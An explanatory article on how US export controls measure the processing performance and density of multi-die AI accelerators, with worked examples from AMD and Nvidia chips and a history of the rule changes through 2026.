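# How US export controls count the performance of AI chips made of several dies

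## What the rules measure and what a modern AI chip consists of

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get government permission before they send the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other destinations. The rules classify chips mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, and performance density (PD) is TPP divided by the area of certain silicon in the chip. Both are properties of an "integrated circuit" (IC). When a processor is made from a single piece of silicon, there is little doubt about what to count. But many accelerators (processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks) now hold a dozen or more pieces of silicon in one housing, some of them from different factories, so their TPP and PD depend on which pieces are counted.

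The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies these rules. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A supplement to the EAR, the Commerce Control List, describes controlled items in entries, each with a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry 3A090 covers advanced computing ICs. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for hardware and the remaining digits for the particular entry. The entry 4A090, in the chapter on computers, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such ICs. The exporter normally works out its product's ECCN itself, then checks whether that ECCN needs a licence from BIS for the destination, the buyer and the use. A high TPP does not by itself ban a sale, because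 BIS reviews licence applications under a published policy that can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. A chip below every threshold can usually be exported without government review, unless the buyer or the use is itself restricted.

Most advanced chips are made in Asia, but US rules still cover many of them. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item made abroad can fall under the EAR because US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. In 2020, BIS widened one of these rules to cover any firm that used US technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Another now covers advanced computing items, so even a bare die shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a packaging plant in a third country can fall under the EAR.

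### From wafer to server

AMD's MI325X is a useful example because it has many parts and BIS has named it in a rule. It starts out on several wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. On each wafer, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, here TSMC in Taiwan) builds many copies of a circuit layer by layer. The foundry tests the copies, and a saw cuts them apart into pieces called dies.

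The MI325X uses two kinds of logic die. Eight small compute dies, of about 115 square millimetres each, do the arithmetic. TSMC makes them on a 5 nm-class process. Four larger dies, which AMD calls I/O dies, are about 370 square millimetres each and come from an older 6 nm process. They hold cache memory, the circuits that connect to the main memory, and the external links. Two compute dies sit on top of each I/O die, with copper contacts joining them face to face. A die designed for this sort of assembly is called a chiplet.

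Why not make one big die? Mostly because nobody can make one that big. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern on to the wafer one rectangle at a time, and on standard machines the rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm, which is 858 square millimetres. A larger circuit would have to run across the seam between two exposures. Manufacturers do this for coarse wiring, but designers of dense logic avoid it. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use a single logic die of 814 square millimetres, so they had almost nowhere left to grow. The twelve logic dies of the MI325X add up to about 2,400. (The newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, print finer features but halve the rectangle, so the pressure to split will get worse.)

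Defects give designers another reason. Suppose flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per unit area. The chance that a die of area *A* has none is then

*Y* = e^(−*AD*).

With an illustrative defect density *D* of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies have no defects, compared with about 89% of 115-square-millimetre dies. The manufacturer can test the small dies before assembly and discard only the bad ones. The gap is narrower in practice because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Each MI325X compute die, for example, has 40 compute units, of which AMD enables 38. Still, a flaw that ruins a small die wastes far less silicon than one that ruins a large die.

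Splitting also lets a designer pay for the expensive process only where it helps. Arithmetic circuits shrink well from one generation to the next, but cache and the circuits that drive signals off the chip hardly shrink at all, so AMD leaves those on the older process. Chiplets can also be reused. For the MI300A, a sister product, AMD kept the same I/O dies and replaced two of the eight compute dies with three dies of ordinary processor cores. However, moving data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one, and an assembly fault can ruin a package of good dies. Nvidia took a more conservative route with its B200, which joins two dies of nearly the maximum size through a link of 10 terabytes per second and presents them to software as one processor.

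A processor needs data quickly to do its arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it. An HBM stack consists of several memory dies, commonly eight or twelve, connected by vertical wires that run through the silicon. At the bottom is usually a base die, which contains the stack's interface to the processor. (Engineers also use "base die" for a different component, a logic die that sits under other logic dies, as AMD's I/O dies do.) The MI325X has eight HBM stacks, with a total capacity of 256 gigabytes and a total bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second.

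The stacks and the I/O dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires and usually no transistors. The interposer can be larger than 858 square millimetres because its wiring is coarse enough to stitch across exposures. It rests on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board with solder contacts underneath. The finished component, with all the dies and memory stacks mounted and connected, is called a package. TSMC does much of this assembly for its own customers, but outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do it too. The memory comes from a separate manufacturer. A die may therefore change hands and cross a border before it is part of a component that can run a program.

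AMD mounts the package on a module, a card roughly the size of a paperback that also holds voltage regulators and connectors. Eight modules plug into one baseboard, which goes into a server with ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies. The server's export status depends on the ICs inside it, because 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain an IC meeting the 3A090 limits. An error in counting the package's performance therefore carries through to the module, baseboard and server.

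### The thresholds

In short, TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The MI325X can perform about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 20,900. PD is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Paragraph .a of 3A090 describes the most powerful ICs, and paragraph .b describes a tier below them.

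| Paragraph | TPP | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any value |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

An IC needs to fit only one row. In the last row, TPP has a ceiling in practice, because any chip at 4,800 or more is already in .a. The MI325X has a TPP more than four times that threshold, so it can be classified without its density. Density matters for slower chips, and the minimum density for coverage rises in steps as TPP falls. Below a TPP of 1,600, neither paragraph applies, however dense the chip.

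Nvidia's products for China show how closely a designer can stay under the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service lists three that the company announced in November 2023, the H20, the L20 and the L2, all modified versions of existing chips. Based on published speeds and die sizes, the H20 has a PD of 2.9 and a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a PD of 3.1, and a PD of 3.2 would put it in .b. The L2's PD of 5.2 is high enough for .b, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the minimum. The H20 is an H100 with most of its arithmetic switched off. Its die is as large as before, so the idle silicon lowers its PD. BIS later required a licence for the H20 anyway, through a demand to Nvidia rather than through the thresholds.

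Paragraphs .a and .b also exclude any IC that its maker has neither designed nor marketed for datacentres, as long as its TPP is below 4,800. For chips not meant for datacentres, density is therefore irrelevant and only the top row of the table applies. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,290, so it falls under .a even though it is a consumer gaming card. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its die measures 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.7, well above 5.92. The RTX 4090 D is outside the entry as a gaming card, but the same silicon would be in 3A090.a if it were designed or marketed for datacentres.

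### How the text reached its present form

BIS has revised the controls repeatedly, so a calculation done under an earlier version can be wrong today. The following changes affect the count.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS created 3A090 and 4A090. The test combined processing speed with the speed of a chip's links to other chips. |
| October 2023 | BIS replaced that test with the present .a and .b, based on TPP and PD, effective November 17, 2023. |
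| April 2024 | BIS corrected and clarified the October 2023 text and kept the thresholds. |
| December 2024 | BIS added 3A090.c, which covers HBM. |
| January 2025 | BIS added a presumption that logic chips from advanced processes belong in 3A090.a, with set ways to overcome it. |
| January 2026 | BIS set a TPP limit for easier licence review of exports to China and Macau. The 3A090 entry stayed as it was. |
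| November 2026 | BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption and set a TPP limit for datacentres that serve Chinese companies remotely. |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the original test. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic performance but with the connection between processors slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In the replacement rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the link criterion, after consulting its technical advisory committees on the new parameters. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said the rewrite was partly meant to simplify the calculations, which it does for a chip with one logic die. BIS also added paragraphs ending in .z to nine other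 ECCNs, so that a product classified under another heading, such as encryption, stays under control if it meets the 3A090 or 4A090 limits.

Unlike the thresholds, the presumption of January 2025 addresses what foundries and OSATs can know about a chip, since they handle it before anyone sells it as a product and may have only the designer's word for what it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to treat certain advanced logic ICs as 3A090.a datacentre chips unless the involvement of an approved or authorised designer, or an approved packaging company, overcomes the presumption. In April 2026, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a date in that arrangement from April 13 to December 31, 2026,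 but did not change how performance is calculated.

Since January 2026, TPP has affected how BIS reviews a license application as well as whether one is required. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China or Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the Nvidia H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit, so 21,000 was very likely chosen with that chip in mind. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chip's specifications. Under the same rule, the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to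 customers in the United States.

The text in force in December 2026 is the control list as amended by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 while BIS collects comments. The amendment uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules have "AI", because an executive order changed the term. It mainly concerns remote access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a datacentre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the limit as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 at one datacentre or across several linked ones, which is about 574 MI325X packages, or 72 servers.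 The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes a new threshold for .a or .b, so the figures in the table of thresholds still apply. The exact wording is in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, a continuously updated online copy of the regulations that is not the official legal edition.

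### Why density is in the test

If the rules limited only TPP and restricted a chip with a TPP of 6,000, a buyer could order two with a TPP of 3,000 and connect them. BIS said it added PD in October 2023 to stop buyers from assembling the computing power of a restricted chip from a larger number of smaller datacentre chips.

Performance density (PD) suits the purpose because it stays the same when a chip is divided. An imaginary chip with a TPP of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of logic has a PD of 7.5. If it is divided into *n* equal parts, each has 1/*n* of the performance and 1/*n* of the area, so its PD is also 7.5. Each half has a TPP of 3,000 and falls under 3A090.a by the second row of the table, as does each third, with a TPP of 2,000. Each quarter has a TPP of 1,500, which is below the floor of 1,600, so neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies to it.

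A minimum TPP is hard to avoid in a density rule, because small chips made on a modern process are dense too. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card, has a PD of about 6 with a TPP below 1,000, and a test of density alone would cover comparable parts sold for modest datacentre jobs. A low minimum may also have looked safe in 2023, because a buyer who wires together many weak chips on circuit boards loses much of their combined speed to the connections and pays for more boards, power and space.

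Advanced packaging weakens that reassurance. Chiplets on a shared interposer exchange data far faster than chips on separate boards, and the MI325X's compute dies are already, in effect, a larger number of smaller chips. The Congressional Research Service warns that packaging may let firms get round the controls by combining several chips made with older processes. The performance density measure offers less protection in that case, because such chips do less arithmetic per square millimetre.

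The meaning of "IC" is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule refers to an IC's bandwidth to "other ICs on the same package", so a package can evidently contain several ICs. Yet the rule's limit of 21,000 looks like a limit for the MI325X only if all eight of its compute dies count together as one IC. A single compute die on its way to a packaging plant measures 115 square millimetres, cannot yet be used as an accelerator, and accounts for an eighth of the total performance. This raises the question of how the control applies to a die shipped before it is packaged.

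## Step one: deciding which object is measured

An exporter classifies the item being shipped, and an accelerator's silicon can ship as a loose die, a package, a module, a baseboard or a complete server. If the item is an IC, the exporter compares its TPP and PD with the thresholds in 3A090. If it is a larger item containing ICs, the exporter turns to 4A090. The distinction matters because performance adds up within an IC but, on the better reading of the rules, not across several ICs. Four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each have a combined TPP of 6,000 if they form one IC, which falls under 3A090.a. If they are four separate ICs on a circuit board, each is below the floor of 1,600 and neither entry covers the board.

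### What counts as an integrated circuit

Entry 3A090 does not define an integrated circuit (IC). In the text the Bureau of Industry and Security printed in February 2025, a note lists kinds of processor that qualify, including graphics processors, neural processors, programmable logic and chips built for a single application. For examples of ICs, it refers to a note under 3A001.a, an older entry that covers things like radiation-hardened chips.

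The note under 3A001.a lists IC types. A 2001 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* has five: monolithic, hybrid, multichip, film type and optical. Three-dimensional ICs were added later. In a correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) put the listed terms in quotation marks to match the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common export controls. Quotation marks on the control list signal a defined term. The definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR. The ones that matter here, shortened, are as follows.

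| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Monolithic IC | Circuit elements formed in or on one piece of semiconductor, inseparable from each other, that perform the function of a circuit |
| Multichip IC | Two or more monolithic ICs bonded to a common substrate |
| Hybrid IC | ICs connected to each other or to other parts for a specific function, with at least one unencapsulated device, joined by typical IC-production methods, replaceable as a unit and not normally capable of disassembly |
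| Three-dimensional IC | Dies or active layers integrated together, with vertical connections that run right through an interposer, substrate, die or layer |
| Substrate | A sheet of base material, with or without wiring, that can hold ICs or separately packaged parts |
| Electronic assembly | Electronic components, ICs included, connected for a specific function, replaceable as a unit and normally capable of disassembly |

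AMD's MI325X fits several of these categories at once. Each of its dies is a monolithic IC. The interposer is a sheet of silicon with wiring on it, which makes it a substrate in the regulatory sense (engineers reserve the word for the small circuit board underneath). The four I/O dies sit side by side on the interposer and together make a multichip IC. The eight compute dies are harder to classify because they rest on the I/O dies and do not touch the interposer. Someone who wanted to exclude them from the count could argue that they are not bonded to a common substrate.

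That argument fails because the definition of a three-dimensional IC covers this arrangement, in which vertical connections pass through the I/O dies to reach the compute dies above. The package is also a hybrid IC, since the manufacturer joins bare dies with chip-making techniques and a faulty package has to be replaced whole, as it can't be expected to work again once taken apart. Nvidia's B200 is a simpler case, with two logic dies bonded to the same substrate.

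These definitions nest. A compute die inside an MI325X is still a monolithic IC, and Part 772 has no rule that a die stops being an IC when a larger one swallows it. But the exporter of a finished MI325X ships the package, and the package is an IC too. TPP under 3A090 is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", so all eight compute dies go into the sum. (How to do the sum is the matter of step two.)

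The nesting also explains why BIS uses "IC" in more than one sense. One rule refers to an IC's bandwidth to "other ICs on the same package", while elsewhere BIS treats the package itself as an IC. The presumption for foundries and packaging companies repeatedly refers to the "final packaged IC", and its transistor count covers every advanced logic die in the final package. The glossary's test for advanced memory likewise allows for an IC that consists of a single die, a package or a stack.

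Once a packaging company bonds the four quarters of the imaginary chip, each with a TPP of 1,500, to a common interposer, they are a multichip IC with a TPP of 6,000, so the designer gains nothing by dividing the chip. Step five covers the status of the quarters on their way to the packaging plant.

### Where the package ends and the assembly begins

The definitions of a hybrid IC and an electronic assembly both describe parts that are connected to perform a specific function and are replaceable as a unit. A hybrid IC must also meet some conditions about how it is built, but the clearest difference is that an electronic assembly, unlike a hybrid IC, can normally be disassembled.

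By that test the MI325X stops being an IC at the edge of its package. A technician can remove the other parts from the module, and unplug the modules from the baseboard. This gives a working classification for each form in which the silicon might cross a border:

| Object | What it is | Entry to check |
|---|---|---|
| One compute die | Monolithic IC | 3A090 |
| The package | Multichip, hybrid and three-dimensional IC | 3A090 |
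| The module | Electronic assembly | 4A090 |
| The baseboard with eight modules | Electronic assembly | 4A090 |
| The server | Computer | 4A090, or a .z paragraph |

The definition of a multichip IC, however, has no condition about disassembly. It requires only monolithic ICs bonded to a substrate, and "substrate" is defined very loosely. An ordinary circuit board seems to fit, since it is a sheet of base material with wiring on it. This raises the question of whether a whole board of processors could count as one IC.

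### The case for counting a whole board

In an explainer on the October 2023 rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University said to calculate TPP and PD for the largest assembled unit, up to a circuit board. On this reading, a company can't avoid the controls by joining chiplets that are each below the thresholds in one package, or by putting several packages on one board. If the board's combined figures exceed the thresholds, the board is controlled. CSET added that the controls had worked this way since October 2022.

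The explainer is right about chiplets in a package, for the reasons already given. For boards, it relies on a footnote, which notes that the EAR define ICs very broadly and interprets the definition to include several packages bonded to a common circuit board. The reasoning is presumably that a board is a substrate, solder is a bond, and the packages contain monolithic ICs.

This is a reasonable reading of imprecise wording, and it would serve BIS's purpose in introducing PD. It would be the natural reading if "multichip integrated circuit" were the only term in the glossary.

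The rest of the glossary makes it harder to count a board of several packages as one IC. A multichip IC consists of *monolithic* ICs bonded to a common substrate, and a modern accelerator package is not monolithic. Its dies are bonded to an interposer, and only the package as a whole is soldered to the board. A hybrid IC can combine ICs of any type, but it must be made by typical IC-production methods and must not normally come apart. Soldering packages to a board is ordinary board assembly rather than IC production, and repair shops routinely remove graphics processors with hot air.

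The reading is also too broad, because it would make nearly every motherboard with two or more soldered chips an integrated circuit, and nearly all motherboards have them. "Electronic assembly" would then describe little beyond boards whose chips all sit in sockets. The drafters made it explicit when they wanted separate chips to count as one device. A note to the glossary's definition of a microprocessor microcircuit adds chip sets designed to work together, which would hardly be necessary if sharing a board already made them one IC.

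### BIS's answer, and the older measure that does add up

While answering a complaint about another issue in October 2023, BIS came close to ruling on which object is measured. A commenter had noticed that powerful computers could fall under two different limits. Entry 4A003.b has a limit in Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which was then 29 weighted teraflops and would soon rise to 70. Entry 4A090 had a limit of 4,800 in the measure that became TPP. The question was which limit applied to a shipment to China.

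In its reply (Topic 19), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the two measures apply to different commodities. Entries 3A090 and 4A090 are based on "the performance of a single chip", whereas the APP formula describes aggregate performance across multiple chips. A computer can exceed both limits, and BIS added a paragraph to 4A003 for that case.

APP measures how fast a digital computer adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that weapons simulations and weather models need. For a machine with *n* processors,

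APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ,

where *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second and *W* is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and 0.3 for others. The sum runs over the processors in the machine. A 2008 edition of the control list from the Bureau of Industry and Security already applied the limit to processors "in aggregation", with a paragraph, 4A003.c, for electronic assemblies. The measure is still in use. AMD (2026) published a table of APP values for its Ryzen processors in April.

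APP is a poor test of AI hardware because it is based on 64-bit arithmetic, and AI hardware mostly works with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so eight of them together have an APP of about 7, well below either 29 or 70. Eight H100s reach about 480. Nvidia reduced the H20's 64-bit performance even more than the rest of its arithmetic.

APP is relevant to the dispute over boards because it has long given BIS a way to add up performance across a machine's processors, and BIS did not use it in 3A090 or 4A090.

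Topic 19 is still weaker evidence than it first appears. BIS gave the answer in the preamble to a rule, which explains the regulation but is not part of it, and the commenter had not asked about boards. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. In the glossary's definition of a monolithic IC, a chip is one piece of semiconductor. In that sense, "a single chip" would stop an exporter from adding up the dies in an MI325X, which would contradict the definition of TPP, so BIS must have meant "chip" in the everyday sense of a packaged product.

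### What 4A090 tests

The text of 4A090 is better evidence. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the original controls, the first version covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing ICs that 3A090 controls. The present version has two paragraphs, .a for the tier in 3A090.a and .b for the tier in 3A090.b. BIS left .b blank by mistake in October 2023 and filled it in the following April with computers, assemblies and components containing ICs, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.b" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

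Under the "any of which" wording, a server falls under 4A090.a if at least one of its ICs meets the limits. A server with seven weak processors and one H100 is covered because of the H100. If no single IC meets the limits, the server does not fall under 4A090.a, however many ICs it contains.

4A090 lists electronic assemblies containing ICs as a separate category, which counts against the board-level reading because that category would be nearly empty if assemblies were ICs. The phrase "any of which" does not refute the board-level reading by itself. If a board is an IC, then a server that contains the board contains an IC over the limit, and the phrase is satisfied.

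Note 4 to 3A090, which is part of the regulation, supports the same reading. An IC excluded from 3A090 because it is not meant for datacentres does not count for 4A090 either. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the note that classification under 4A090 depends on whether the item contains an IC that meets the limits. For example, 4A090 does not cover a workstation with four Nvidia RTX 4090 D cards, which are outside 3A090 as gaming cards, even though the workstation's total TPP is about 18,800.

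### Testing both readings on the HGX H20

The disagreement has large consequences for a product that Nvidia actually sold. The HGX H20 is a baseboard with eight H20 processors, linked so that they can work on one model together. Each H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a PD of 2.9. Adding processors raises the TPP but not the PD. (The table leaves out the board's switch chips, which would lower the density a little.)

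| H20s counted as one IC | TPP | PD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside .a and .b |
| 2 | 4,736 | 2.9 | 3A090.b |
| 3 | 7,104 | 2.9 | 3A090.a |
| 8 | 18,944 | 2.9 | 3A090.a |

If each chip is a separate IC, the HGX H20 contains eight ICs, none of which meets the thresholds, and it needs no licence under 4A090. If the whole board is one IC, it has nearly four times the TPP needed for 3A090.a, and exports to China would have faced a presumption of denial.

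From 2024, Nvidia openly sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s in China without a licence, often in eight-processor servers. BIS ended the sales in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, based on the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth and not on the combined arithmetic performance of a board. This history is hard to reconcile with the board-level reading. BIS would have had to overlook open sales of equipment in its most restricted tier for more than a year, and then impose a new licence requirement on goods that already needed one.

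But the H20s on an HGX board are not bonded to it. Nvidia solders each package to its own module, which plugs into connectors on the baseboard and is held down by screws. The largest bonded object is therefore a module with one H20, whose TPP is 2,368 on either reading. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the footnote in the CSET explainer, which concerns packages bonded to a common board, but it still applies to the broader advice to total the performance of any circuit board, because the HGX is a circuit board with eight separately packaged chips on it.

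A cleaner test would be a board with several processors soldered directly to it. Nvidia's A16, a card for virtual desktops, has four small graphics processors on one board, but their combined TPP is only about 1,150, so it falls below the floor whether they are counted together or separately. Four H20s soldered to a single board would distinguish the two readings, because they would count as either four ICs with a TPP of 2,368 each or one IC with a TPP of 9,472.

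The single-chip reading is probably correct there too, given Note 4 and the problems the other reading causes for the rest of the glossary. An exporter with a product like that would still be wise to ask BIS for a classification before shipping it. A later section discusses whether the rule should count boards.

### When one chip changes the status of a whole machine

So far the one-chip test has worked in the exporter's favour, but it can also work against the exporter. One commenter on the 2022 rule objected to a civilian machine coming under control because of a single IC, and compared 4A090 to the "see-through" rule in the State Department's arms regulations, under which a military part stays controlled after somebody builds it into a civilian product.

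The EAR are usually less strict about built-in parts. Under a general interpretation that the Bureau of Industry and Security quotes in its 2024 rule, a bearing built into a machine before shipment "loses its identity as a bearing". The commenter wanted chips to be treated similarly, so that 4A090 would not cover the computer unless the chip had been built in to avoid a licence.

In its answer to Topic 25, BIS refused to remove 4A090, because without it a seller could avoid the control on chips by shipping them inside computers. BIS also rejected the comparison with a see-through rule, because the exporter classifies the computer, not the chip inside it, and the computer's entry reflects how a powerful IC changes the computer's technical characteristics. Exporters already had to consider the processor when calculating a computer's APP.

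A true see-through rule would apply to any product containing the chip, but 4A090 applies only if the product is also of a kind that falls in the computer chapter of the control list. This difference may not seem to matter to an exporter whose server needs a licence because of one chip.

Responding to another commenter's question about appliances, the Bureau of Industry and Security said under Topic 26 that an item must be a general-purpose computer to fall under 4A090. It does not put network security or DNA sequencing appliances in Category 4, which covers computers. The exporter should first classify the machine as if it had no 3A090 chip and no encryption, so a DNA sequencer containing an H100 is still classified as a DNA sequencer. If the machine is classified as a computer, 4A090 probably applies.

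BIS treats routers and switches similarly in Topic 20. It said it had not meant the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router as a computer even if the router met the limits of 4A090. It warned that the encryption entries could cover some of these products, because those entries also cover general-purpose computing equipment that encrypts data.

### The .z paragraphs

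Encryption is the main reason why 4A090 could not do the job alone. Most servers encrypt data, and an encrypting server may belong under an encryption entry instead of a computer entry. A very fast one may belong under 4A003 because of its APP. The 2022 rule dealt with this through a catch-all for any other item on the control list that met the 3A090 or 4A090 limits, so exporters had to work out for themselves which entries it affected. In 2023, BIS replaced the catch-all with named paragraphs, all ending in .z:

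- 3A001.z, for other ICs and electronic components
- 4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z, for other computers and related equipment
- 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z, for encryption and security hardware
- 5D002.z and 5D992.z, for the corresponding software

The test for a computer in these paragraphs is the same as in 4A090. Under Note 4, they all cover a computer only if it contains an IC that meets the limits, so they do not allow the performance of several chips to be summed. The note also excludes the memory thresholds of 3A090.c, so a server does not fall under a .z paragraph just because it contains HBM.

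Under the first version of the rule, putting a restricted AI chip into a 4A003 computer made the computer easier to export to much of the world. A 4A003 computer normally needs a licence for every destination except Canada, for national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had exempted the new .z items from that requirement and applied a narrower one that covered only certain groups of countries. BIS restored the older requirements in April 2024, and said it wanted to prevent exporters from inserting a chip to get more generous licence exceptions.

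The same correction split 3A001.z into four paragraphs so that each would carry the right reasons for control. One of them covers pulse discharge capacitors and superconducting electromagnets that also meet the performance limits of 3A090. Presumably no product falls under it, since neither capacitors nor electromagnets multiply numbers.

### Where the sum across chips does appear

Exporters do have to add up the TPP of the ICs when they apply for a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, as it stood in August 2026, applicants must state the total TPP of each item they want to export, calculated by "adding the TPP for each integrated circuit". A server with eight MI325X packages would be listed with a total TPP of about 167,000.

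That figure does not affect whether the server falls under 4A090, which the exporter has already determined by finding one IC over the limit. BIS needs the total for other purposes, such as tracking how much computing power goes to a country. The January 2026 cap on shipments to China and Macau, for instance, depends on totals of this kind. The application must also include the server's APP, in a different box. APP is also summed across chips, and it does not determine the 4A090 classification either.

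The instruction is further evidence that TPP is counted per IC rather than per board, because it assumes that an item can contain several ICs, each with its own TPP. The limit of 21,000 for easier licence review also supports this reading. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but datacentres usually buy it on boards of eight, which have a combined TPP of about 126,700. If BIS applied the limit to the board, one of its own two examples would usually be sold at about six times the limit.

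## Step two: adding up processing performance across dies

Once the exporter has settled that the package is the IC, the next job is to calculate its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the method in October 2023 in technical notes at the end of entry 3A090, and its April 2024 corrections list no change to them. For one processing unit,

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

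Here *M*, which BIS calls "MacTOPS", is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the unit can do per second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The exporter makes this calculation for every processing unit on the IC and adds the results.

### What goes into the formula

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (*D* = *A* × *B* + *C*). Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiply-accumulates.

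The 2 reflects the chip industry's convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second is therefore advertised at 300 trillion operations per second. BIS adopted the convention so that the formula would match the advertised numbers, so an exporter who starts from a datasheet can skip the 2 and multiply the advertised rate by the bit length.

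The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. *C* doesn't affect it, so an operation with 8-bit *A* and *B* counts as 8-bit even though chips usually keep the running total in 32 bits. If *A* has 16 bits and *B* has 4, the operation counts as 16-bit. Developers often compress a model's stored weights to 4 bits but leave the data flowing through it at 16, so a circuit built to multiply the two would count as 16-bit.

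BIS gives an example that reaches the 3A090.a threshold in two ways:

- 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second: 600 × 8 = 4,800
- 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second: 300 × 16 = 4,800

Many chips can process numbers of more than one bit length, and halving the length typically doubles the speed. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels this out, so it usually makes no difference which of the speeds on the datasheet the exporter uses.

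When a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest TPP counts. For example, Nvidia's B300 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, three times as many. Its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, so the exporter has to use 54,000. A designer therefore can't get a chip a lower TPP by slowing it at one bit length if another bit length still gives the higher figure.

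BIS requires exporters to calculate TPP from a chip's speed on dense matrices, where the hardware skips no multiplications, but datasheets may advertise a higher speed. Since 2020, Nvidia's datacentre chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. If a developer prunes a network so that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the hardware ignores those two and its peak speed doubles. The H100's datasheet leads with 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which assumes sparsity, as noted in a footnote. The dense figure is 1,979 trillion. Using the sparse figure would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value.

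The speed is also a theoretical peak. It assumes that every circuit is busy on every clock cycle, which never happens for long. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, it reported using 38 to 43% of the peak. TPP doesn't account for this shortfall, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for memory can have the same TPP as one that doesn't.

BIS wants the rate "at its maximum value theoretically possible" and assumes that this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in "annual or brochure", presumably a misprint for "manual or brochure". The brochure is evidence of the maximum, but an exporter would be unwise to treat it as the definition, because printing an artificially low speed would not change the chip's theoretical maximum. BIS also asks for a datasheet, the TPP and the performance density from exporters who want to use Notified Advanced Computing, an exception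 that lets some less sensitive chips go to China after advance notice instead of a full licence application. The datasheet also helps BIS see what market the chip is for.

### Why BIS gave up "bits × TOPS"

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, used a measure called bits × TOPS, which is bit length times trillions of operations per second. The threshold was already 4,800, and CSET describes TPP as extremely similar to the older measure. The main difference is that BIS has now defined what to count.

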